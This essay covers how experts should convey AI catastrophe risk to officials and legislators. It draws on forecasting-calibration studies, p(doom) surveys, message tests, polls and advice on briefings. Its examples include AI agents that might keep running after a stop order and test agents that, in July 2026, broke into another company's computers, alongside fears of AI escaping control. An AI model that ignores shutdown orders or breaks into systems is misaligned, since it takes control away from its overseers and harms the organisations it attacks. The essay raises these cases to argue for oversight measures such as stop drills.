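Good forecasters lose accuracy when they give up numbers. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into categories as coarse as the official phrases, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. But those forecasters could learn from a steady supply of similar questions, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have none.

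### How often confident officials are wrong

Calibration is how closely the probabilities people state match how often their claims prove true. If a well-calibrated person says "90 per cent" about a hundred claims, about 90 of them will be true. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that most national security officials are far from this standard. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners at four military colleges in North America and Europe. They made 63,130 assessments of questions such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

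When the officials gave a claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only about 57 per cent of the time. Claims they put at 10 per cent were true 32 per cent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, at 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, since 32 per cent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

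Such overconfidence raises the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better. If 57 of 100 claims are true, someone who says "90 per cent" every time has a squared gap of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 on each true claim and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 on each false one. The average is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or 0.354.

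| Stated chance | Cost of each true claim | Cost of each false claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.354 |
| 57% | 0.185 | 0.325 | 0.245 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Someone who knew nothing and always answered "50 per cent" would easily beat the confident official, and would do almost as well as someone who stated the true frequency. Across all the questions, 68 per cent of the officials scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering "50 per cent". The officials did have useful knowledge, since the claims they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96 per cent of them would have improved their scores by making every answer less certain.

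A little training improved officials' estimates. A randomly selected group spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all would have scored better with less extreme answers. This group's average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who had not read this. The improvement is impressive for two minutes of training, but the group still did worse than if it had answered "50 per cent" to every question. Each official took only one survey, so the study did not test whether the effect lasts.

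These were quick answers to survey questions, many of them hard, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts even found them underconfident. However, the officials in Friedman's surveys were more overconfident about future events than about present facts, and a briefing on an unprecedented danger is mostly about the future.

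### The pull towards believing false threats

Friedman also found that officials tend to believe whatever claim they are asked about. He asked some of them for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100 per cent. Over 280 such questions, they added up to 110 per cent on average, and the total exceeded 100 per cent for 244 of them. People may find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false.

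Friedman's result suggests that once officials are seriously considering a threat, they may be too ready to believe in it, although experts on unfamiliar dangers usually expect the opposite. He thinks this bias may help explain why governments inflate threats. That is a guess, because most of his questions did not describe threats to the person answering, but it would fit the missile gap. Friedman's own example is Iraq. In 2002 American analysts concentrated on whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets.

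A briefer who wants an official to be right, and not merely alarmed, should therefore describe the alternatives too. She is probably overconfident herself, so she should also ask colleagues for their estimates before she hears herself say "almost certainly". For the invented warning about AI agents on a government network, she might write this (the figures are invented too):

> We think it unlikely (about 30 per cent) that any agent would still be running a minute after a stop order. It is more likely (about 70 per cent) that every agent would have stopped by then. We have low confidence in these figures because nobody has run a drill on this network, and we would learn much more from running one.

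The wording names a specific event and a time limit, so a drill can prove the briefer wrong. The number keeps the official from reading "unlikely" as "it won't happen". If the briefer's colleagues gave estimates from 10 to 50 per cent, she should report that range and explain why the estimates differ. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was there at 60 per cent, while other analysts said 40 (KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014)). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". A president who hears both figures needs to know whether the analysts saw different evidence or weighed the same evidence differently, because sharing evidence reduces only the first kind of disagreement.

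### What surveys say about extinction

Journalists and legislators ask most often for the probability of human extinction, which people in the field call "p(doom)". No drill can test this forecast. Some AI experts put the probability at 99 per cent and others at practically zero.

The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of the answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Both "the typical researcher says 5 per cent" and "researchers say 16 per cent on average" are accurate, so a briefer who uses one should mention the other.

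The result also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a nearly identical question from people who had chosen to attend an event about the risk at Harvard University. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5 per cent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent.

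*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the latest expert panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, just before the attack on Hugging Face. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10 per cent of the world's people within a five-year period. Their median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. They thought a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, was far more likely, with a median estimate of 62 per cent by 2050, compared with 35 per cent among the public.

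| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% |

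A briefer can't average these figures or treat them as a trend, because the questions differ. A staffer who asks a chatbot instead will get an answer that looks more settled than it is. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 per cent, with most close to it. He thinks their answers probably reflect what people have written, including the published polls, so their agreement isn't evidence of expert consensus.

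In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the reasons behind the spread in estimates. He asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with a set of statements, but did not collect probabilities. Their answers formed two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Experts who knew less about safety research were more likely to see AI as a controllable tool. For instance, 41 per cent of those unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15 per cent of those who knew the term.

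Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Scepticism may also lead people to read less of it, since those who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about a tenth of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Reading a short passage about AI risk hardly changed anyone's mind. Still, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so experts who disagree about the probability may agree that the problem deserves work.

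### Whether such numbers belong in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. She can count similar past cases, but there are none for extinction caused by AI. She can calculate from a trusted model, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has such a model of technological progress and politics. Or she can offer her own judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that takes AI dangers seriously, also acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

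A forecaster's record on other questions does not show whether her estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Such errors would barely affect her Brier score, and it would take about a trillion scored forecasts to show reliably that she was the worse forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that AI researchers' estimates of the risk are too high, because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to go into AI research.

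Their deepest objection is political. A government that restricts people's freedom should justify this to them, and "experts feel that it is about 5 per cent" is a poor justification. Officials may also not understand the figure. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent.

Forecasters have replied that vagueness has drawbacks too. Molly Hickman, of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities let others check who was right and hold people to account. Her argument works for forecasts of AI progress over the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, but not for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to check them.

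An official who refuses to give a probability still makes a judgement about it, but hides it. Suppose a yearly stop drill costs $10 million and would halve the chance of a $100 billion accident that year. The drill is worth its cost if the chance of the accident is above 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. An official who rejects the drill because "nobody knows the probability" is acting as if the chance were lower than that, unless he doubts that the drill would work or has a better use for the money. Stating the threshold lets others dispute his judgement.

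Narayanan and Kapoor make hidden judgements of this kind themselves. They write that Khan's 15 per cent is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which implies a threshold near 0.015 per cent. They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. In a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be so sure of that if the uncertainty is as deep as they claim.

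However, the threshold calculation is less useful if extinction replaces the $100 billion accident, because the possible loss is then so large that almost any measure passes, however small its chance of helping. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. They are right that a survey median cannot justify halting an industry. But a stop drill needs only a very small probability to be worthwhile, and they themselves advise choosing policies that help across a wide range of estimates.

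An expert should answer a legislator who asks for p(doom), because a refusal sounds evasive. The expert could say: "In 2023 the median AI researcher said 5 per cent, but many said zero and some said over 50. Nobody has a tested way to calculate it. My proposal makes sense even if the true figure is far below 5 per cent." The expert should include the last sentence only if it is true of the proposal.

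### Asteroid 2024 YR4

New evidence will change any figure an expert gives, and the change can look like incompetence. Astronomers faced this problem in early 2025. In late December 2024 they had discovered asteroid 2024 YR4, which was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, and they calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The published chance of an impact passed 1 per cent on 27 January and reached 3.1 per cent on 18 February. Six days later NASA put it at 0.004 per cent.

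Many people naturally took the rise as a sign that the asteroid was getting more dangerous, and the fall as a sign that the alarm had been a mistake. Neither was true. The first observations left a wide range of possible paths, and the Earth, about 13,000 kilometres across, took up a small part of it. Suppose that the range is a million kilometres wide and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The chance of a hit is then 1.3 per cent. Better observations narrow the range to 400,000 kilometres, and if the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to just over 3 per cent. Narrow it again, and the Earth will usually turn out to lie outside, so the chance drops to almost nothing. (The widths are invented, but the real estimate changed for the same reason.)

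A 3.1 per cent chance of impact meant there was about a 97 per cent chance that the figure would eventually fall to zero. The European Space Agency had explained in January that such figures often rise before they drop, so the fall in February matched what it had told people to expect. Astronomers had also agreed beforehand that a 1 per cent chance of impact from an object of this size would trigger a formal notice to governments, so nobody had to decide at the time whether the number was high enough to mention.

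AI experts can copy the procedure, though their estimates will be much rougher. An expert who puts the chance of a failed stop order at 30 per cent should say at the first briefing what would raise or lower that estimate, and which result would make her contact the official again. ODNI requires analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from the last one, and she can do the same in her update: "In June we said 30 per cent. Every agent has since stopped in two drills, so we now say 15."

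Unlike the asteroid's orbit, what she is estimating will keep changing. If the supplier installs a more capable model the next month, the two drills will be weaker evidence about the new agents, and she may have to raise the figure again.

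## Opening with extinction or with nearer harms

An expert who thinks AI could kill everyone has to decide how early in a meeting to say so. Some advocates would say it first and plainly. Others would start with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs or chatbots that endanger children, and raise the larger danger later, if at all. Researchers have tested both kinds of message, but mostly on the public.

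### Saying the worst first

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for bluntness in a 2025 essay, *A case for courage*. He thinks many people in AI policy play down how worried they are, and that listeners notice. He argues that if a speaker seems embarrassed to suggest that AI could kill everyone, the audience will find the idea embarrassing too. ControlAI's briefers also raise extinction early, and cite the 2023 statement in support.

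A plain opening also makes the request easier to understand. A legislator who has heard only about biased hiring software won't see why an expert wants the government to be able to halt the training of an AI model. She may also feel deceived if she later learns the real reason from a journalist.

### Starting with harms people recognise

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that extinction is the wrong subject for a public campaign. It singles out "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, as a message most people will probably dismiss. People tend to push away reminders of death. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI that rapidly improves itself sounds unreal to them. And they engage most easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, but nobody has lived through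 an AI takeover.

A parent can easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and Britain's AI safety summit that autumn. They rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and the lawsuit that followed. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use harms like this to build support, then direct that support towards safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and other measures that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

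They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanation applies to AI. One of their examples of successful persuasion, the 1983 film *The Day After*, was about nuclear war, which also threatened everyone. They reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, the lack of precedent is a bigger obstacle than the size of the danger, and the attack on Hugging Face may have since reduced that obstacle.

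### The message tests

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling as reasons to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last. The paper's summary ranks extinction last in every demographic group, but the detailed results rank it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

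This method ranks the themes, so one has to come last even if every message would have persuaded people. It also uses only three sentences to represent each theme. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's ranking. Without it, the theme would have landed exactly in the middle, with people picking it as best and worst about equally often. A badly written extinction message could have lowered the extinction theme's ranking in the same way.

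Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran the other main test, a randomised trial of 11 arguments about AI's harms with 3,467 people. It summarises the trial in *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026). Environmental damage was the strongest predictor of willingness to act and extinction the weakest. A technology founder's essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, dates the trial of British adults to March 2026 and gives scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

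A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the best argument at 100 and scaled the others to it. If so, the 14 shows where extinction ranks, but not what percentage of people it moved. The petition total covers everybody in the trial, so it can't show whether readers of the extinction argument signed less often. The lab also found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action. But it assigned arguments at random, not emotions, and people who are already inclined to act may get angry more easily.

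The two tests agree about extinction but not about jobs, which came first in America and well down the list in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include an environmental theme, so nobody knows whether it would have beaten jobs in their test too. According to the lab, people mention job loss more often than any other harm when unprompted, so what people worry about is a poor guide to what they will act on. In *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), the Contentious Politics of AI Network cites research by the same lab in which AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, and infers that it is the most likely cause of protest. The lab's result for jobs is a reason to doubt that inference.

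The lab warned in its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail in a real campaign. It also listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders. The Fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, so a result favouring environmental messages suits it. The lab registered its plan in advance, which limits the room for bias, but an expert who cites the trial should mention the connection.

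The founder's essay treats events as confirmation of its argument. The campaign group PauseAI drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair, because signing a petition is much easier than marching, and the petitioners were trying to stop a specific building.

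### Whether extinction warnings distract people

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wanted people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*. Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and registered their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

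A briefer can therefore mention extinction without fearing that listeners will stop caring about discrimination or deepfakes. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate should make room for both kinds of risk. But the experiments measured concern, and a person can worry about both more easily than a committee can find time for hearings on both. Kayser-Bril alleged that extinction warnings changed what European politicians did about the AI Act, and a study of headline readers can't settle whether they did.

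### What the polls measure

Polls about AI and extinction seem to contradict one another. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), hardly anyone thought of AI when asked what might end humanity, but later American polls found majorities who fear it. In one such poll, YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults in October 2025, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives the results. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll, and AP-NORC published its own in October, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

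| Where and when | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2024 | Name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years | 9% named AI |
| United States, October 2025 | Judge how likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% said somewhat or very likely |
| United States, September 2026 | Say how concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% said somewhat or very concerned |
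| United States, October 2026 | Judge the pace of AI development | 64% said too fast, 8% too slow |

Most of the difference between the first two rows probably comes from the wording. The British respondents had to think of AI themselves and could give only three answers, and 58 per cent named climate change. The pollster described the danger to the Americans, who only had to agree. "Concerned" is also a weaker word than "likely", since somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent may be very concerned about it. The September poll also came after the attack on Hugging Face and in the month of Coxon's resignation, so these figures can't show how much opinion has changed. Measuring that would require putting the same question to similar samples at different dates. The AP-NORC question is not about extinction, and many people may think AI is moving too fast because they are worried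 about their jobs.

The founder's essay cites the Seismic Foundation for a fall in concern about loss of control from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. But Trippenbach, who works at Seismic, writes with his colleagues that such concern has held steady at around 60 per cent in various polls. They describe only one round of fieldwork, in June 2025, when Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). The essay's earlier figure therefore presumably comes from another survey with a different question. A briefer should check both questions before quoting the fall as a trend.

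Seismic's surveys are more useful for judging priorities. When people listed important problems, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When asked directly about AI, 60 per cent were worried about its effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. A legislator can infer from the recent polls that voters won't laugh at a speech about extinction, but can't infer that many voters will base their vote on the issue. In the YouGov poll, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

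### From voters to legislators

No one took part in these experiments as a legislator. The experiments tested which messages would make someone sign a petition or write to a representative. A legislator who receives the letter instead needs a reason for a decision that she can defend. She can also question an expert for half an hour, whereas a survey respondent reads a few sentences.

Even the founder who argues against opening with extinction makes an exception for legislators, because ControlAI has used that opening to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back its campaign. Some legislators are much less receptive. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, although it could not rule out a catastrophe.

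A British climate campaign gives indirect evidence on how time and voters matter. CAST's *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) evaluated local screenings of a 50-minute film, usually followed by discussion. Of the attendees surveyed within 80 minutes of the start, 59 per cent intended to contact a politician, compared with 74 per cent of those surveyed after more than two hours. Each extra screening in a constituency was associated with 17 per cent higher odds that its MP would sign the campaign's call in a given week, so five extra screenings were associated with roughly double the odds (1.17⁵ ≈ 2.2). These associations may not be causal, because people who stay for two hours are probably keener to begin with, and constituencies with many screenings may have MPs who already agree. The film also used both approaches, since it linked a planetary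 danger to food prices and energy bills.

Trippenbach and colleagues still think the public has to come first. They argue that when voters rank an issue low, officials and organised interests decide it, and that the technology lobby is likely to win in Washington. But low public interest leaves a well-briefed legislator more freedom to act. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with results including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and Britain's AI Security Institute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which suggests that a measure without much public support may not survive a change of government.

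Legislators also listen with particular voters in mind. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, based on a survey of 2,911 British adults in December 2025, describes a group that leans towards the Reform party, relies on traditional media and has strong views on children's safety and national sovereignty. Its author thinks politicians already think about these voters and that policy advocates, who mix mostly with urban people online, may not. An expert can ask the legislator's staffer beforehand what constituents write in about.

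### Matching the opening to the request

What an expert is asking for is usually the best guide to which harm to mention first. An expert who wants limits on superintelligence has to mention extinction early, because no smaller harm would justify those limits. An expert asking for a narrower measure can open with a more limited harm.

| Audience | Request | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Write to a representative | A harm close to home that the proposed law would reduce |
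| Legislator in a long private meeting | Limits on the most powerful future models | The gravest risk, then how it could come about |
| Legislator with ten minutes | A yearly stop drill for government AI agents | The Hugging Face attack |
| Staffer | Draft wording for an amendment | The amendment, then the reason for it |

The message tests set extinction against harms of quite different kinds, such as job losses and water use. Both took place before July 2026. An expert can now begin with an incident that is recent and concrete and also bears on loss of control. For the stop drill, she might say:

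> In July, AI agents in a company's test broke into another company's computers. I worry that more capable agents could one day escape human control altogether, and that huge numbers of people could die. This amendment deals with an early step by requiring each agency to prove once a year that it can switch off its AI agents.

Nobody has tested this opening on legislators either. It does explain the request and avoids hiding the expert's main concern.

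### How each opening fails

A blunt warning of extinction may meet disbelief. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason people gave for rejecting the 2023 extinction statement was that other problems mattered more, while 23.4 per cent of those who disagreed did not accept that AI would cause extinction. Adding an argument doesn't always help. In the surveys described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people estimated the risk from AI, read one argument and then estimated the risk again. In the first survey, they were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, which is a problem for briefers who rely on the 2023 statement's signatures, although politicians may respond differently from survey respondents. The arguments that did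 best described ordinary human processes getting out of control, so an expert who meets disbelief could try explaining how competition pushes companies to give AI systems more access than they can supervise.

The other danger is fatalism, since a legislator may believe the warning but conclude that nothing she could do would matter. There is less evidence for this than its frequent mention suggests, but a briefer can easily guard against it by making the request straight after the warning.

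Opening with nearer harms may lead to a law that doesn't address the main danger. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht expects a successful mass movement to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and inequality, because the arguments about loss of control are too complicated to sustain one. Its members would have little reason to insist on measures against loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their strategy might get no further than symbolic bans or age limits for chatbots. Political conflict may also put people off. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) concluded from an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy that politicising AI makes people harder to mobilise.

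Supporters of the gradual approach point to Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed a campaign by the father of Molly Russell, a girl who died after seeing harmful material on Instagram. The government has since moved to bring AI chatbots under the Act. This shows a law prompted by one harm can be extended, but it was extended to cover sexual deepfakes, another harm people could already see.

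Before choosing a nearer harm to open with, an expert can ask how the resulting law would have affected the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An age limit on chatbots or a rule about the water that data centres use would have made no difference. A requirement for outside engineers to check that test agents cannot reach other companies' computers might have stopped the attack.

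## Briefing legislators and testifying at hearings

An expert can warn legislators in a private briefing or at a public hearing. A briefing is a meeting, usually of 30 to 45 minutes, with a member or a staffer. At a hearing, witnesses invited by a committee make short statements and answer questions on the record. Briefings are much easier to get, so most experts will start with one.

### Getting a meeting

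When García Martínez began briefing British parliamentarians for ControlAI, she looked for people who already took an interest in AI. This was slow, so she also wrote to members with no known interest, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, so the office rarely has anyone who can study AI. If a member didn't answer, she kept writing. Nobody got angry and some thanked her, because a busy office tends to answer whatever is at the top of the inbox.

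American legislators' offices respond better to email that is plainly meant for them. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four randomised trials of emails to legislators and staffers. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by their committees helped most often.

Committees also determine whether a meeting can lead to action. Akash Wasil, an AI policy advocate, met 50 to 70 congressional staffers in 2023 and found many of them curious and without settled views. After he published an account of the meetings, a reader who had tried similar work noted that it didn't mention committees or their chairs. The reader warned that the members with the least power are the easiest to meet, and that their staff are skilled at making visitors feel heard. Wasil agreed that committees were extremely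 important and added that a bill needs at least one committee member to champion it. An expert with time for ten meetings should therefore identify the committees that could take up her request before looking for offices likely to agree to meet.

A briefer should read what the member has said about AI. In Britain, she can search Hansard, the official record of Parliament, by name and keyword. Staffers are the best people to test a new explanation on, because they ask more questions than members do and will admit what they don't understand.

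### Starting from what the listener knows

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". The attacks of 2026 have probably made that view less common, but someone who still holds it won't follow an argument that begins with misaligned agents.

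She borrows a rule from Eliezer Yudkowsky. People who fail to explain something have usually gone one step back towards what the listener already accepts, when they needed to go back two or more. For the invented warning about AI agents that ignore a stop order, an explanation might run like this:

1. A chatbot answers questions. An agent also does things, such as opening files, sending messages and running programs.
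2. Engineers write ordinary software line by line. They train an AI model on huge amounts of data instead, and then test what it does.
3. They therefore can't read through the code to check that an agent will stop when told. They have to try it.
4. Nobody has tried it on this network.

Explaining a risk in steps lets a listener who gets lost at the third step go back to the second, which isn't possible with a single abstract claim such as "we lack robust guarantees of corrigibility."

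García Martínez suggests "AI is grown, not built" as the sentence a member can repeat to colleagues. It sums up the second step. A critic could object that engineers make many deliberate choices during training. The member can agree and still correctly say that nobody can read the result like ordinary code, so the phrase is fairly safe to give to members.

She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe before the public uses them. This comparison is riskier because it assumes that AI is a dangerous industry, which is the point in dispute. She also finds that the conversation can drift into the details of bridges and use up the meeting.

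Some objections rest on a belief that the listener hasn't stated. One parliamentarian told ControlAI that if a company's system posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it". García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, since few people think so once they consider it. Other listeners assume that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to deceive anyone, and correcting this before describing a case of deception saves time. Defeatists ask how a government that cannot remove suicide videos from the internet could manage something as powerful as AI. García Martínez answers that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so the time to act is now. This is a good reason to hurry, but it doesn't show that acting will work, so a better answer is to request something that an agency could carry out next month.

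### The request and the follow-up

Politicians are polite to visitors and rarely say that a briefing wasted their time. García Martínez therefore ignores compliments and watches for actions, such as a signature, an introduction to a colleague or an offer to host an event in Parliament. A briefer has to ask for something specific to get such a response.

In Washington the request should include wording. Many staffers asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation, and they wanted a short version laid out like a bill. They didn't expect to adopt it unchanged, but they disliked being told of a new problem and left to invent the solution. About halfway through his meetings he started bringing a one-page summary, and he wished he had done so sooner. For the stop drill, the draft could be one sentence:

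> The head of each agency that operates AI agents shall, at least once a year, order all such agents to stop, record how long each takes to stop, and report the results to Congress within 30 days.

A lawyer would immediately ask what counts as an AI agent and whether the reports are secret. The expert should have answers to both questions, but the staffer can forward the sentence before they are answered.

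The staffer will also want to know who supports the proposal and who opposes it. Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, writes that "What does group X think about your policy?" was among the most common questions his staff heard. Offices prefer bills that can pass, so telling the staffer that the suppliers will probably object to the cost is more useful than saying nothing. An expert who works for a university or a charity should check the lobbying rules before asking for a particular law, because American charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying.

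A half-hour with the staffer might go as follows:

| Minutes | What the expert does |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Says who she is, who pays her and that she will ask for an amendment |
| 3–6 | Asks what the office has done on AI and what it is worried about |
| 6–14 | Describes the Hugging Face attack, then goes through the four steps |
| 14–17 | Says how likely she thinks a failed stop order is, and why she is unsure |
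| 17–19 | Hands over the draft sentence and a one-page explanation |
| 19–27 | Answers questions, and writes down any she can't answer |
| 27–30 | Asks what the office will do next, and who else she should see |

She should send the missing answers within a day or two, while the staffer still remembers the questions. After that, she needs a reason to come back. Green-Lowe's group met most of the staffers responsible for AI about once a quarter, partly to introduce them to technical experts and to constituents who shared the group's concerns.

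### Counting signatures

ControlAI has the best-documented results of any group that briefs legislators on AI risk. By 5 May 2026, after 16 months, 125 British parliamentarians had signed its statement. It had about three advisers, who each averaged about 2.6 signatories a month. Of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign, 48.5 per cent signed.

These figures come from an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, who conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding. They disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI, and that ControlAI supplied some of the data and commented on a draft.

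They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. The table uses their figures for four of the campaigns but divides them by the number of staff who dealt with Parliament.

| Campaign | Politicians who signed | Months | Parliamentary staff | Signatories per staff member per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | 125 | 16 | About 3 | 2.6 |
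| Zero Hour (a climate and nature bill), from 2020 | 246 | About 66 | 1–2 | 1.9–3.7 |
| People's Pledge (an EU referendum), from 2011 | 87 | About 12 | 3–5 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (a climate law), from 2005 | 412 | 42 | 10–20 | 0.5–1.0 |

On this measure ControlAI did about as well as Zero Hour. That is impressive, because Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, while ControlAI began with no contacts and a subject that few members had heard of. But the Big Ask, which had the lowest rate, ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008. A campaign evidently doesn't need a high rate of signatures to get a law passed, and the table gives no evidence that a high rate is enough.

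There was also no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 125 would have supported similar regulation anyway. Legislators who accept a meeting about AI are presumably more open to the message than those who ignore the email. Not every signature came from a meeting, either. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, and 48.5 per cent of 160 is about 78, so many of the other signatories probably signed by email or before their meeting began.

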